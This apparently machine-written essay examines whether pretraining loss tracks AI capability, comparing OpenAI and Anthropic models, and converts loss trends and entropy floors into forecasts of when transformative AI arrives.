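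OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. The evaluation settings varied, so small differences in score may mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to attribute to the settings alone.

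For several years, pretraining loss would have been a poor guide to OpenAI's progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. It attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that time to later training and the move to reasoning models.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failing to scale pretraining, in which case the recent rate may not last. According to Radar Digital, capabilities did not accelerate by a similar factor.

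Converting this trend into growth in effective compute also requires assuming a floor. Suppose the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 applied to OpenAI's code and the loss fell by 0.05 nats, which takes about four months at the recent rate. If the loss started 0.2 nats above the floor, that fall would equal 0.8 orders of magnitude of compute, or growth of 2.5 orders a year. If it started 0.4 nats above, the fall would equal 0.4 orders, or growth of 1.2 a year. An error in the floor can therefore change both the compute requirement and the growth rate used to convert it into a date.

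OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed something close to a fixed loss target. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues for using loss to compare developers and set shared safety standards. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss fell by 0.156 a year, OpenAI's models would cross that range in under two months. At the earlier rate, they would take eleven months. Both estimates assume that loss falls in a straight line, with no floor. If the floor for this code is close to 0.68, the last part of the fall will take much longer. Davidmanheim adds that a shared threshold would be misleading, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI.

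A forecaster who converts a loss-based requirement into a date should count only the algorithmic gains that lower pretraining loss. Ho and colleagues estimated their sixfold yearly gain from benchmark scores, which also rise with reinforcement learning. Adding all of it to effective compute would make the loss appear to fall faster than it does. Gains from training after pretraining reduce the pretraining compute required for a given level of ability. If they reduced it by one order of magnitude, transformative AI would arrive 0.8 years earlier at g = 1.3 and 3.3 years earlier at g = 0.3, regardless of the assumed entropy floor.
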